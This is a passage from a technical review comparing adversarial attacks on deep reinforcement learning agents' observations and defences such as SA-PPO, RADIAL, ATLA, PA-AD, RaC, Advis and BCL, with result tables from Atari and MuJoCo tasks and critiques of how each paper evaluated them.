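Neither DQN defence loses much score to PGD attacks at 1/255. RADIAL-DQN's lead in Bank Heist and Freeway is about as large without an attack, so it reflects better play rather than better protection. Longer training may partly explain the lead, since RADIAL-DQN trained for 10.5 million steps in total and SA-DQN for 6 million. Under perturbations larger than those used in training, RADIAL-DQN has a large advantage in two games. In Road Runner at 5/255, it kept more than half of its score, while SA-DQN kept 7%.

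The undefended A3C agents did surprisingly well under PGD at 1/255, and in Bank Heist the undefended agent even beat RADIAL-A3C. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the max-pooling layers in A3C's network help, because they pass on only the largest value in each small patch and so ignore many small changes. They also suggest that A3C's training is more random, which may help the agent recover from an occasional wrong action. PGD at 1/255 is therefore too weak to distinguish a defended A3C agent from an undefended one.

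### RADIAL-PPO and SA-PPO under MAD

Oikarinen and colleagues trained agents on robot tasks for about 4 million steps each and attacked them mainly with MAD. The perturbation budget during training was 0.075 for Walker2d and Hopper and 0.15 for HalfCheetah.

| Task | Agent | No attack | 0.0375 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | PPO | 3,635 | 1,969 | 1,283 | 670 |
| | SA-PPO | 3,776 | 3,924 | 3,264 | 3,652 |
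| | RADIAL-PPO | 5,252 | 5,108 | 4,475 | 3,895 |
| Hopper | PPO | 2,741 | 2,034 | 1,524 | 970 |
| | SA-PPO | 3,585 | 3,365 | 3,165 | 2,248 |
| | RADIAL-PPO | 3,738 | 3,685 | 3,252 | 2,499 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 5,566 | 5,518 | 5,179 | 1,484 |
| | SA-PPO | 4,175 | 4,169 | 4,179 | 4,173 |
| | RADIAL-PPO | 4,724 | 4,630 | 4,480 | 4,009 |

At the training budget, RADIAL-PPO clearly beats SA-PPO only on Walker2d. The two are within sampling error of each other on Hopper, and SA-PPO is slightly ahead on HalfCheetah. The Walker2d result is respectable because SA-PPO trains against MAD, the attack used here. But on Hopper and Walker2d, SA-PPO agents had kept two to three times as much return under MAD as under Robust Sarsa, so these figures probably overstate what RADIAL-PPO would keep under a stronger attack.

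Oikarinen and colleagues also tested a compounding attack, which uses a learned model of the robot's dynamics to predict three steps ahead, then perturbs the observation to move the robot as far as possible from its predicted path. It was about as strong as MAD. On Hopper at 0.075, for example, RADIAL-PPO earned 3,439 under it and 3,252 under MAD. Although this attack looks ahead, it is designed to move the robot off course, not to lower its reward. Oikarinen and colleagues call the results preliminary.

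A later comparison, *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (ICLR 2026), reversed the ranking. Li and colleagues trained 17 agents with each method and reported the median. SA-PPO beat RADIAL-PPO under both MAD and Robust Sarsa on all four tasks. On Walker2d at 0.05, SA-PPO earned 4,833 under MAD and 2,775 under Robust Sarsa, while RADIAL-PPO earned 2,316 and 1,239. Even without an attack, their RADIAL-PPO agent earned only 2,531, less than half the return Oikarinen and colleagues reported. Li and colleagues were testing baselines for their own method and may have tuned RADIAL less well than its developers did. Still, the two sets of results together give no good reason to rank either defence above the other on robot tasks.

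### Attacks that raise the score

Some agents in these experiments scored higher under attack than without it. An attacker can always leave the observation unchanged, so the worst-case return cannot exceed the ordinary return, and it cannot rise as the attack budget grows. A rise that is not due to noise therefore means that the attack was far from the worst possible.

Many of the rises in return are small enough to be due to chance, including RADIAL-DQN's gain in Freeway and SA-PPO's higher return on Walker2d at 0.15 than at 0.075. Others are too large to be chance, such as that of a Hopper agent that Li and colleagues trained directly for worst-case return, which earned 2,101 without an attack and 3,156 under the critic attack.

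Oikarinen and colleagues explain that PGD is designed only to change the agent's action, so if the agent was not playing optimally, the new action may be better than the old one. The critic attack is designed to cause bad actions, but it identifies them with a value estimate that may be wrong. The Hopper agent's ordinary return was about a third below that of an undefended agent, which left plenty of room for an attack to improve its actions by accident.

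### Ordinary return

Defended agents sometimes earn higher returns than undefended ones even without an attack. On Humanoid, SA-PPO raised the ordinary return from 5,271 to 6,624 with SGLD and to 6,401 with relaxation. Zhang and colleagues repeated the training at least 15 times with each method and found a consistent advantage. SA-PPO also reached high returns with the original learning rates, which had limited ordinary PPO's returns, so the penalty seems to make training on this task less sensitive to its settings. SA-DDPG raised the median agent's ordinary return by about half on Ant. On Walker2d, the increase was 77% with SGLD and more than 100% with relaxation.

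On HalfCheetah, the defences had the opposite effect. In experiments by Oikarinen and colleagues, SA-PPO's ordinary return was 25% below PPO's and RADIAL-PPO's was 15% below. The undefended agent also scored higher than both under the MAD attack at a budget of 0.075. The defences helped against this attack only at 0.15, where the undefended agent lost almost three quarters of its return. The loss of ordinary return also seems to vary between implementations, since both defences lost only about 5% or 6% on HalfCheetah when Li and colleagues retrained them.

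On Atari, the reduction in ordinary return was mostly small. SA-DQN with relaxation scored 30 in Freeway, compared with 34 for an ordinary DQN. In Bank Heist, it scored about 6% less than the ordinary DQN.

### Training time and variation between runs

RADIAL-DQN takes 17 hours to train, including the ordinary training that comes first, compared with 35 hours for SA-DQN. Oikarinen and colleagues describe RADIAL-DQN as roughly six times faster when that first stage is excluded, which is the relevant figure for someone who already has a trained agent to protect.

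Faster bounds may explain only part of the saving in training time, since RADIAL-DQN also seems to compute about half as many. It updates its network on 128 stored observations after every eighth step, so it bounds the network's output for about 72 million observations in 4.5 million steps. According to its pseudocode, SA-DQN updates on 32 observations after every step, or about 144 million over the 4.5 million steps that use the penalty. For robots, training time hardly matters with either method, since a complete RADIAL-PPO run took about an hour and a half on a desktop processor.

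Variation between training runs is a bigger problem when comparing methods. Zhang and colleagues attacked all of their 15 or more PPO and SA-PPO agents per task, and SA-PPO did better at the median and at both quartiles. This is much stronger evidence for the penalty than the single-agent results in their main table. Oikarinen and colleagues' standard errors measure variation between episodes, so they are little help in predicting the results of a second training run.

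Results for undefended Walker2d agents suggest how much returns can differ between papers. Under MAD with a budget of 0.05, PPO earned a return of 4,469 in Zhang and colleagues' experiments and 4,507 in Li and colleagues'. It earned only 1,969 in Oikarinen and colleagues' experiments, even though the budget was smaller, at 0.0375. The difference could come from the training run, the length of training or the attack settings. The gap of about 2,500 is twice RADIAL-PPO's lead over SA-PPO on the same task at 0.075.

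### Why robust training can settle for a low return

SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO keep PPO's ordinary loss and add a term for robustness. Li and colleagues dropped the ordinary loss and trained the agent only to maximise its return under the strongest attacker that a gradient search can find, a method they call adversarially robust policy optimisation (ARPO). Compared with ordinary PPO, ARPO cut the ordinary return by 32% on Hopper, 56% on Walker2d, 72% on HalfCheetah and 68% on Ant. But the agents became much harder to attack. On Ant, their lowest return under six attacks was only 4% below their ordinary return.

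They explain the loss by the path that training has to take. Imagine three policies, with small changes leading from the first to the second and from the second to the third:

| Policy | Ordinary return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | 20 | 18 |
| Clumsy walk | 50 | 5 |
| Steady walk | 100 | 90 |

Ordinary return improves with each change, but worst-case return starts at 18 and would have to fall to 5 before reaching 90. Gradient ascent only takes steps that seem to improve the objective, so training for worst-case return stays with the shuffle, although the steady walk is better by both measures.

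Li and colleagues found such traps in a problem with two states and two actions, where about a third of all starting policies led to a robust policy with a low return. They also prove that the robust policies can form two regions joined at a single policy, so that almost every path from one region to the other passes through vulnerable policies. Neither result shows how common traps are for a robot's neural network, where noisy or inaccurate gradients from the attacker could also hold back training.

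The explanation also fits SA-PPO and RADIAL less closely, because their ordinary loss still trains the agent to seek higher returns. Something similar can still happen if the robustness term is too strict, which is probably why RADIAL-DQN's Road Runner score collapsed with a larger safety margin.

### Training against a weaker attacker

As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose BARPO, which replaces the strongest attacker with the MAD attack during training. MAD maximises the KL divergence between the agent's action distributions on the true and the perturbed observation. Since it doesn't aim to minimise the return, it should lower the clumsy walk's score by less and make the valley shallower. The agent maximises its return under these perturbations, whereas in SA-PPO the agent acts on true observations and the loss penalises the divergence.

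Li and colleagues support the choice with a theorem about attackers that take a few small gradient steps to lower the return. If such an attacker changes the action distribution by a small KL divergence, the return falls by at least an amount proportional to that divergence. Because the theorem assumes an attacker that already aims to lower the return, it does not prove that the perturbation with the largest divergence does much damage, and the earlier results under MAD suggest that it often doesn't.

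The full method, BAR-PPO, also includes PPO's ordinary objective. The table gives medians over 17 training runs, first for the ordinary return and then for the lowest return under six attacks, two of which train an attacker by reinforcement learning.

| Task | PPO | ARPO | ARPO + ordinary objective | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,699 / 1,130 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
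| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,206 / 2,496 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,997 / 1,086 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,390 / 1,185 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Adding the ordinary objective to ARPO is enough to recover nearly all of the lost ordinary return. The weaker attacker mainly improves the return under attack, which it more than doubles on HalfCheetah and Ant. Without the ordinary objective, it also raised ARPO's ordinary return by 75% to 156%. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, the lowest return of this version, with the weaker attacker but no ordinary objective, was higher than the full method's, so the ordinary objective still reduces robustness somewhat there.

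BAR-PPO's advantage over SA-PPO depends on the task. Under the Robust Sarsa attack, BAR-PPO earned 4,646 on Walker2d and 4,265 on HalfCheetah, compared with 2,775 and 2,727 for SA-PPO. SA-PPO was slightly ahead on Hopper (1,407 to 1,340) and Ant (4,396 to 4,171).

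## Results under attackers trained against the agent

The fixed attacks search for perturbations that cause an immediately harmful action. Suppose an attacker can make a walking robot stumble, which loses it 5 points, or lean slightly, which loses it nothing now but lets the next perturbation knock it over. A fixed attack picks the stumble, while an attacker trained over many episodes against the same robot can learn to choose the lean.

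### The attacker's learning problem

Finding the worst attack on a fixed, memoryless policy means solving an ordinary MDP, because the agent is simply part of the attacker's environment. If the attacker shows the observation $\hat s$ in state *s*, the probability of each next state is

$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a).$$

This depends only on the current state and the attacker's choice, as an MDP requires. An algorithm that can train a robot to walk can therefore train an attacker to make it fall if the sign of the reward is reversed.

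In 2021, Zhang and colleagues turned this into an attack that later papers call SA-RL. A neural network takes the true state and outputs a change to each coordinate of the observation, and the attack clips any change that exceeds the budget. The attacker perturbs the agent's observations for a batch of steps, then updates its network with PPO. The attacker needs to run the agent but doesn't need the agent's weights or gradients.

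The method is meant to find an optimal attacker, but a neural network trained on a limited number of steps may not become one, so Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks. The table gives their results as the return without an attack, the lowest return under five earlier attacks (including MAD and Robust Sarsa), and the return under SA-RL.

| Task and budget | PPO | SA-PPO |
|---|---|---|
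| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,167 / 794 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,130 / 1,076 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,472 / 1,336 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 3,668 / 2,908 |
| Ant, 0.15 | 5,687 / 268 / −872 | 4,292 / 3,412 / 2,511 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 7,117 / 489 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,283 / 3,028 |

The earlier attacks nearly stopped the undefended Ant and HalfCheetah agents, while SA-RL made them run backwards. SA-PPO still helped on every task, but SA-RL reduced its return by a further 21% on Walker2d and 26% on Ant. This comparison does not include RADIAL.

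### PA-AD: choosing the action first

The SA-RL attacker has to choose a change for every coordinate of the observation. Hopper has 11 coordinates, but Ant has 111 and a stack of Atari frames has 28,224. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, reduce the problem by noting that a perturbation can do harm only by changing how the agent acts.

The PA-AD attack has two parts, a director and an actor. The director is trained by reinforcement learning to choose the direction in which to push the agent's action or action probabilities. The actor then uses the agent's weights to search for an allowed observation that pushes the agent as far as possible in that direction. In Atari, the director works with at most 18 actions instead of thousands of pixels.

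Sun and colleagues prove that dividing the attack between a director and an actor need not weaken it. Among all the policies that perturbations can produce, at least one of the most damaging lies on the outer boundary, where no allowed perturbation could push the agent further in the same direction. A perfect director and actor would therefore find a worst-case attack. In practice, the actor's gradient search may stop short of the boundary, and the director may not learn the best direction.

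Sun and colleagues report that PA-AD beat the earlier attacks across their Atari and MuJoCo tests. Its advantage should be largest on images, because robot observations have far fewer coordinates, which makes SA-RL's task much easier.

### Training the agent and attacker together

A learned attacker can also be used to train the agent. In alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), Zhang and colleagues hold the agent fixed while the attacker learns, then hold the attacker fixed while the agent learns, and repeat. The agent acts on perturbed observations and receives the resulting reward, which gives it an incentive, absent in SA-PPO, to avoid states where a wrong observation would be dangerous.

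When the attacker is fixed, the agent faces a partially observable MDP, because its observation no longer identifies the true state, and earlier observations may help. Zhang and colleagues showed this on their small grid with traps, where a standard solver found a controller with eight memory states that earned nearly the full reward under attack. For robots, they gave the agent an LSTM as memory.

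Each cell is for the agent with median robustness among 21 trained with the same method. It gives the agent's return without an attack, then its lowest return across six attacks, including SA-RL.

| Task and budget | SA-PPO | ATLA | ATLA with LSTM | ATLA with LSTM and SA penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 2,559 / 976 | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
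| Ant, 0.15 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

In the paper's table, ATLA without memory had a lower return under attack than SA-PPO on all four tasks, although the paper's text describes an advantage for ATLA on Hopper and Walker2d. Memory alone did not protect the agents either. Under attack, the return of an ordinary PPO agent with an LSTM fell to 784 on Hopper and −886 on HalfCheetah.

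Adding the SA penalty to ATLA with an LSTM raised the lowest return by about 3,050 on Ant, 2,320 on HalfCheetah and 550 on Hopper, but only 20 on Walker2d. Zhang and colleagues explain that ATLA improves the policy's choices while the penalty makes the network less sensitive. The result supports combining them, but the table has no SA-PPO agent with an LSTM, so it doesn't show how much of the combination's lead over SA-PPO comes from the LSTM.

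The LSTM agents may also be harder to attack. The proof that the attacker faces an MDP assumes a memoryless agent. If the agent has memory, the attacker needs access to the memory's contents as well as the current state, and without both it may miss the worst attack.

PA-ATLA is the ATLA defence with PA-AD as the attacker during training. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* reports that WocaR-PPO earned 20% more reward than PA-ATLA on Walker2d under the strongest attack, with about half the training steps and time. The PA-ATLA agent had learned to hop on one leg, and may have overfitted to its attacker. The WocaR-PPO agent lowered its body, which is a more obvious way to avoid falling.

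### 2,328 attackers per agent

In the largest of these tests, from September 2026, Andam and colleagues retrained SA-PPO, RADIAL-PPO and a version of WocaR-RL, then compared them with combinations of these methods and with their own RaC methods, which adjust the penalty weight during training. Every agent had two hidden layers of 64 units and trained for 2 million steps.

For each method and task, the experiments used 2,328 trained attackers: 432 Robust Sarsa, 600 SA-RL and 1,296 PA-AD. The paper describes each attacker as having different settings, but its search ranges give 776 combinations, each apparently run with three random seeds. Earlier papers used far fewer attackers, for example 30, 50 or 216.

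One complete sweep took about 1,382 CPU-hours: 935 for PA-AD, 275 for SA-RL and 172 for Robust Sarsa. The sweeps for eight methods on three tasks took about 33,168 CPU-hours, or nearly four years on one processor core, excluding agent training and the tests used to select agents.

The table gives the ordinary return, then the lowest return under the three kinds of attack. Each score is an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half) over 1,000 episodes.

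| Method | HalfCheetah, 0.15 | Hopper, 0.075 | Walker2d, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| RADIAL + SA | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR-RL + SA | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
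| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

On Walker2d, SA lost 93% of its return and RADIAL lost 83%, but the two combined lost only 13%. On HalfCheetah, both methods worked well alone and the combination worked better. On Hopper, however, the combination beat RADIAL but scored slightly below SA, and even the best agent lost more than 40% of its return.

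The results on Walker2d and HalfCheetah agree with Andam and colleagues' bounds, which favour combining the terms but are too loose to predict the size of the gain.

On each of the three tasks, a RaC method had the highest return under attack. RaC-Radial was best on Hopper and Walker2d, but on HalfCheetah it scored 300 points below plain RADIAL. RaC-Mono, which is designed to improve the worst-case return at every update, did well on HalfCheetah and poorly on Walker2d.

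The tolerated loss η, which was meant to be easier to choose than a penalty weight, also needed tuning. Under the Robust Sarsa attack, RaC-Radial scored 888 on HalfCheetah with η = 10%, 4,680 with 20% and 3,769 with 50%. RaC-SA did best with 50% on HalfCheetah, 20% on Hopper and 10% on Walker2d. The main results use the best setting for each task.

### The WocaR-RL agents lack a smoothness penalty

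WocaR-RL normally includes its own SA penalty, weighted by the importance of each state. The RaC paper uses "WocaR-RL" to mean the worst-case value term alone and lists the version with an SA penalty separately. In a companion paper, *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) report the same WocaR-RL scores and state that they added no SA loss to the other methods.

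The WocaR-RL pseudocode includes the weighted penalty, but two details suggest that the tested agents trained without it. The settings list only one robustness weight for WocaR-RL, although the full method needs two. Convex relaxation also took only 0.01 hours of WocaR-RL's training time, compared with 0.6 hours for SA. Computing the penalty by relaxation for every batch would have taken much longer, although training could have used a gradient search instead.

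The scores of −89 and 185 therefore match "WocaR-RL + SA" more closely and are probably not results for the full method. Andam and colleagues also found that the released WocaR-RL code leaves out the state weights, which makes the match closer. The same code uses a fixed budget of 0.01 to compute the set of actions an attacker can cause. The attacks used budgets of 0.05 to 0.15, so the critic's estimate is not guaranteed to be a lower bound on the return.

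### Why SA collapsed on Walker2d

SA's lowest returns in the 2021 and 2026 results are close on Hopper, at 1,076 and 1,129, but not on Walker2d, where they are 2,908 and 401 at the same budget. The 2026 figure for Walker2d may be lower because those tests used more attackers. The companion paper compares agents by their average return under the worst few per cent of attackers. On Walker2d, SA has a higher average than Advis, Andam and colleagues' own method, when the average includes more than about the worst 2% of attackers, or 47 attackers.

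Advis never fell below 2,155 under any attacker, so SA's average under its worst 47 or so attackers must also have been at least about 2,155. Only some of those attackers can have reduced SA to around 401. If 1% of all attackers are that strong, a test with 30 randomly chosen attackers has about a three in four chance of including none of them.

The SA agents that Andam and colleagues trained may also have been less robust than those from 2021. They tried penalty weights up to 0.1, while the original SA-PPO search went up to 1, though the two programs may scale the penalty differently. They first selected agents with high ordinary returns, which could have removed agents that gave up some return for robustness. The new agent's ordinary return was 6,129, and the 2021 agent's was 4,487.

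RADIAL may have been at a similar disadvantage. Its developers weighted the ordinary and adversarial losses equally for PPO. Andam and colleagues' pseudocode adds the weighted adversarial loss to the full ordinary loss, and they again searched weights no higher than 0.1. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, the adversarial loss had at most a tenth of its original relative weight. RADIAL's weak results on Walker2d and Hopper may therefore be little evidence of how it performs with the tuning its developers recommend.

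### One selected agent per method

Andam and colleagues trained with three random seeds but reported one agent for each method and task. After discarding agents with low ordinary returns, they removed those that did badly against 40 Robust Sarsa attackers. They ran the full set of attacks on the rest and reported the agent with the best result. Another agent trained with the same method would probably do worse. The ATLA paper reports the median of 21 agents, which is a better guide to a typical training run.

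This selection also favours methods with more settings to try. The listed ranges give 72 combinations for SA and 144 for a RaC method at each tolerance, or 432 over the three tolerances. If Andam and colleagues tried them all, RaC had more chances to produce an unusually robust agent. They also compared their own methods with others they had retrained, so an independent replication would be valuable.

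The interquartile mean has a different problem, which is that it ignores the worst quarter of episodes. An agent that earns 5,000 in 80% of episodes and 500 in the other 20% has a mean return of 4,100 but an interquartile mean of 5,000. The worst-case return is an expected value, so an estimate of it should include the low-return episodes.

The reported score can also understate an agent's average return. SA's score of 401 on Walker2d has a standard deviation of 2,097, which suggests that some attacked episodes went well. For example, if about one episode in six earned close to 6,100 and the rest earned about 400, the standard deviation would be roughly that large and the mean would be about 1,300. SA would still have lost more than three quarters of its return, but less than the table suggests. RaC-Radial's standard deviation on Walker2d was also large, between 1,333 and 2,002 depending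 on the attack.

RADIAL's released code takes the minimum of PPO's objective over the lowest, highest and ordinary action probabilities, whereas its paper uses only the worst one. The two give the same value if the bounds are valid. When an action's advantage is positive, the objective never falls as the probability rises, so the lowest probability gives the minimum, and when the advantage is negative, the highest probability does.

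A mistake in the original SA-PPO code may have had more effect. Its SGLD search multiplied the noise by an additional small step size, and the error carried over into later programs. With so little noise, the search may barely move away from the true observation. This could have weakened the penalty in agents trained with SGLD, but it does not affect agents trained with convex relaxation.

### Advis: reweighting unattacked episodes

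The companion paper introduces Advis, which tries to account for a whole sequence of perturbations without training an attacker or another network. It starts with ordinary episodes and uses RADIAL's formula to compute a worst-case probability $\hat\pi$ for each action. It then estimates the return under attack by giving each episode *i* a weight:

$$\hat J=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\prod_t\frac{\hat\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big)R_i .$$

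Here $R_i$ is the episode's return. This is importance sampling, which uses data from one policy to estimate the return of another. In the earlier one-joint example, the bounds multiplied the probability of a good torque by 0.87 and that of a bad one by 1.17. Ten good torques in a row would give a weight of 0.25, and ten bad ones a weight of 4.8. Over hundreds of steps, the weights can approach zero or grow very large. Advis therefore works on shorter stretches of an episode and usually rescales the weights to sum to 1.

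Training can maximise the estimate, reduce its squared difference from the ordinary return, or penalise it only when it is below the ordinary return. None of the three was best on every task.

The estimators are unbiased or consistent, as Andam and colleagues describe them, only if $\hat\pi$ is a real policy whose probabilities sum to 1, which RADIAL's formula does not guarantee. The formula also uses advantages that ignore later perturbations. Early in training, the estimate can exceed the ordinary return, which a true worst-case return never does. Advis is therefore better understood as a training signal than as a measurement of worst-case return.

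The companion paper tested Advis and new ATLA agents against the same range of attackers. Each cell again gives the ordinary return and the lowest return under attack.

| Method | HalfCheetah, 0.15 | Hopper, 0.075 | Walker2d, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

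On all three tasks, Advis's lowest return is higher than that of SA, RADIAL, the reduced WocaR-RL and both versions of ATLA. But the paper doesn't compare Advis with combinations of methods. On Walker2d, RADIAL + SA kept a return of 3,977 and RaC-Radial kept 4,644, about twice as much as Advis. RADIAL + SA and RaC-SA also did better than Advis on HalfCheetah. Advis has the highest score in the two papers only on Hopper, where it leads RaC-Radial by 82 points, with standard deviations of around 300.

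The ATLA agents had no LSTM and no SA penalty, so these results do not cover the strongest version of ATLA from 2021. They agree with the earlier finding that alternating training without memory often leaves an agent vulnerable.

### How much an untried attacker could change

Of the 24 agents in the RaC paper, Robust Sarsa found the lowest return for 13, SA-RL for 8 and PA-AD for 3, even though Robust Sarsa had the fewest attackers and needed the least computation. Many of its leads were small, but some were large, so SA-RL and PA-AD did not come close to solving their MDPs for those agents. An attacker that solved its MDP exactly would do at least as much damage as any other attacker within the budget, and Robust Sarsa could not have beaten a nearly exact solution by much.

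PA-ATLA on Walker2d is the clearest case of one kind of attack finding a loss that others missed. None of the 600 SA-RL attackers brought the agent's score below 4,701, and none of the 1,296 PA-AD attackers brought it below 3,737, but Robust Sarsa reduced it to 1,624. Without Robust Sarsa, the agent would have appeared to keep 65% of its return instead of 28%.

Leaving out one kind of attack gives a rough idea of how much adding another might lower the scores. Without SA-RL, Advis would have scored 3,190 on Walker2d instead of 2,155, and RaC-Radial 4,510 on HalfCheetah instead of 3,728. Without PA-AD, RaC-Mono would have scored 2,667 on Walker2d instead of 1,603. On Hopper, leaving out any one kind of attack changes no score by more than about 160 points, partly because most agents there have already lost most of their return.

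A new kind of attack could plausibly remove another 1,000 to 2,000 points from some Walker2d agents and several hundred from some HalfCheetah agents. The loss could be larger, since all three existing attacks could be missing the same weakness.

Trying more settings of the same attacks may add less. Andam and colleagues tested up to 56 randomly chosen Robust Sarsa settings against PA-ATLA and found no stronger attack than their grid of settings had. But the strongest 5% of PA-AD settings overlapped little across six defences, so a small set of attackers that works well against one agent may be a poor test of another.

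High scores are most convincing when they are similar under different attacks. On HalfCheetah, RADIAL earned 4,028, 4,037 and 4,033 under the three attacks and 4,054 without one, and its returns varied about as much with an attack as without. RaC-SA earned between 4,802 and 4,831 on the same task, with standard deviations below 100. These agents could still be vulnerable to an untried attacker, but it would have to find a weakness that all 2,328 attackers missed.

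## Perturbations outside the training assumptions

SA-PPO, SA-DQN and RADIAL all train against one kind of perturbation, in which each coordinate of the observation changes by at most ε. A real sensor's error may exceed ε or take a different form, and an agent may have to work in environments it did not encounter in training.

### Budgets above the trained one

Much of RADIAL-DQN's apparent protection at 5/255, five times its training budget of 1/255, was due to a weak test. In Pong, the agent kept the maximum score of 21 at 5/255 under ten-step PGD. Wu and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, attacked the released agent with 30 steps, and its score fell to −17.7. At the same budget, its Bank Heist score was 1,183 under the ten-step attack and 582 under the most damaging of their four attacks. In Road Runner, the corresponding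 scores were 23,820 and 7,195.

Loose bounds from interval bound propagation (IBP) make it difficult to protect an agent against larger perturbations by training with a larger ε. Suppose two actions have Q-values of 10 and 8, and IBP allows each to move by 0.3 at a budget of 1/255. The intervals are far enough apart that RADIAL-DQN's adversarial loss is 0. If the intervals widen in proportion to ε, then at 10/255 they are [7, 13] and [5, 11], and the loss is 10, even if no real perturbation can move either Q-value by more than 0.5. Training can always lower this loss by making the network less responsive to the frame, including the parts the agent needs. When Wu and Vorobeychik kept raising ε with RADIAL's loss, the ordinary return often fell sharply, and the return under attack also fell.

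### Raising the budget in stages

Their method, bootstrapped opportunistic curriculum learning (BCL), starts from a RADIAL-DQN agent and raises ε in steps of 1/255. Each stage has up to three parts:

1. BCL trains several agents at the next budget, usually three or five, all starting from the best agent so far.
2. It attacks each new agent and keeps the one with the best combination of ordinary return and return under attack.
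3. In one version, it also tests that agent at higher budgets and skips any that the agent already withstands.

When BCL trains on RADIAL's IBP bounds, it selects agents by ordinary return alone and never skips a budget. BCL can also train on attacked observations. The loss then uses the Q-values on one damaging observation instead of the bounds, so it is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

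The table gives the median score of three training runs for each BCL method, without an attack and at three attack budgets. Each score under attack is the lowest from four attacks. The attack-trained agents did not skip budgets.

| Game and budgets (in 1/255) | RADIAL-DQN | BCL with IBP bounds | BCL with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: 0 / 10 / 20 / 25 | 21 / −21 / −21 / −21 | 21 / 21 / −20.9 / −21 | 21 / 21 / 21 / 21 |
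| Freeway: 0 / 10 / 15 / 20 | 33.2 / 17.1 / 13.4 / 7.9 | 33.1 / 33.4 / 25.9 / 21.2 | 34.0 / 28.8 / 21.6 / 17.4 |
| Bank Heist: 0 / 5 / 10 / 15 | 1,350 / 582 / 0 / 0 | 1,226 / 1,226 / 1,224 / 229 | 1,286 / 1,144 / 989 / 251 |

In Road Runner, the attack-trained agent scored 11,405 at 10/255, compared with 495 for RADIAL-DQN. In Bank Heist, using IBP bounds until they stopped helping and then switching to attacks gave the best result, 962 at 15/255.

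The Freeway scores at 20/255 are less impressive than they look, because an agent may need little information from the screen to reach them. The early RADIAL-DQN agent that probably ignored most of its input also scored about 21 there.

IBP training also gave less consistent results at these budgets. In Pong at 10/255, two of the three IBP-trained BCL agents scored 21 and the third scored −21. All three attack-trained agents scored above 20 even at 25/255, which is about a tenth of the full brightness range.

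The improvement took far more training. The attack-trained Pong agent in the table used 66 runs of 4.5 million frames each, or about 300 million frames, while RADIAL-DQN used one such run after its ordinary training. Computing time alone doesn't explain the result, because the version that skips budgets scored 20.9 at 25/255 with an average of about 19 runs, while a simple curriculum with one run per budget scored −21 with 25 runs. However, the simple curriculum started from an ordinary DQN agent instead of RADIAL-DQN.

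Some of these agents are also hard to test. In Pong, IBP training at larger budgets produced networks whose gradients are almost zero nearly everywhere, so an attack that follows the gradient may find nothing even where damaging perturbations exist. Wu and Vorobeychik therefore added an attack that tries 1,000 random starting points for each frame and uses the one that leads to the lowest-rated action. One agent trained directly at 25/255 scored 20.8 under PGD at 10/255 but only 9.9 under this attack. None of their four attacks trains an attacker against the agent, so the worst-case returns of the BCL agents could be much lower than those in the table.

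Certificates from randomised smoothing also weaken as the allowed perturbation grows. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) reports that the certified expected return drops rapidly to zero, and proposes training the agent to increase the certified perturbation size. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) similarly seeks a policy that earns a high ordinary return and provably avoids safety violations up to as large an ε as possible. This differs from maximising worst-case return, since a policy can avoid every violation and still earn little under attack.

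### Brightness, rotation and compression

An image can also change in ways that fall outside a small range around each pixel's value. If the camera view shifts by one pixel, the brightness at the edge of an object may change by 100 steps or more, although the picture looks almost the same to a person.

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested agents on six changes of this sort: brightness and contrast, compression artefacts, perspective, blur, rotation and shifting. None of them requires access to the agent's weights. The study measures harm by

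$$\text{impact}=\frac{\text{ordinary score}-\text{score after the change}}{\text{ordinary score}-\text{minimum score}},$$

so 0 means no loss and 1 means that the agent gets the minimum score.

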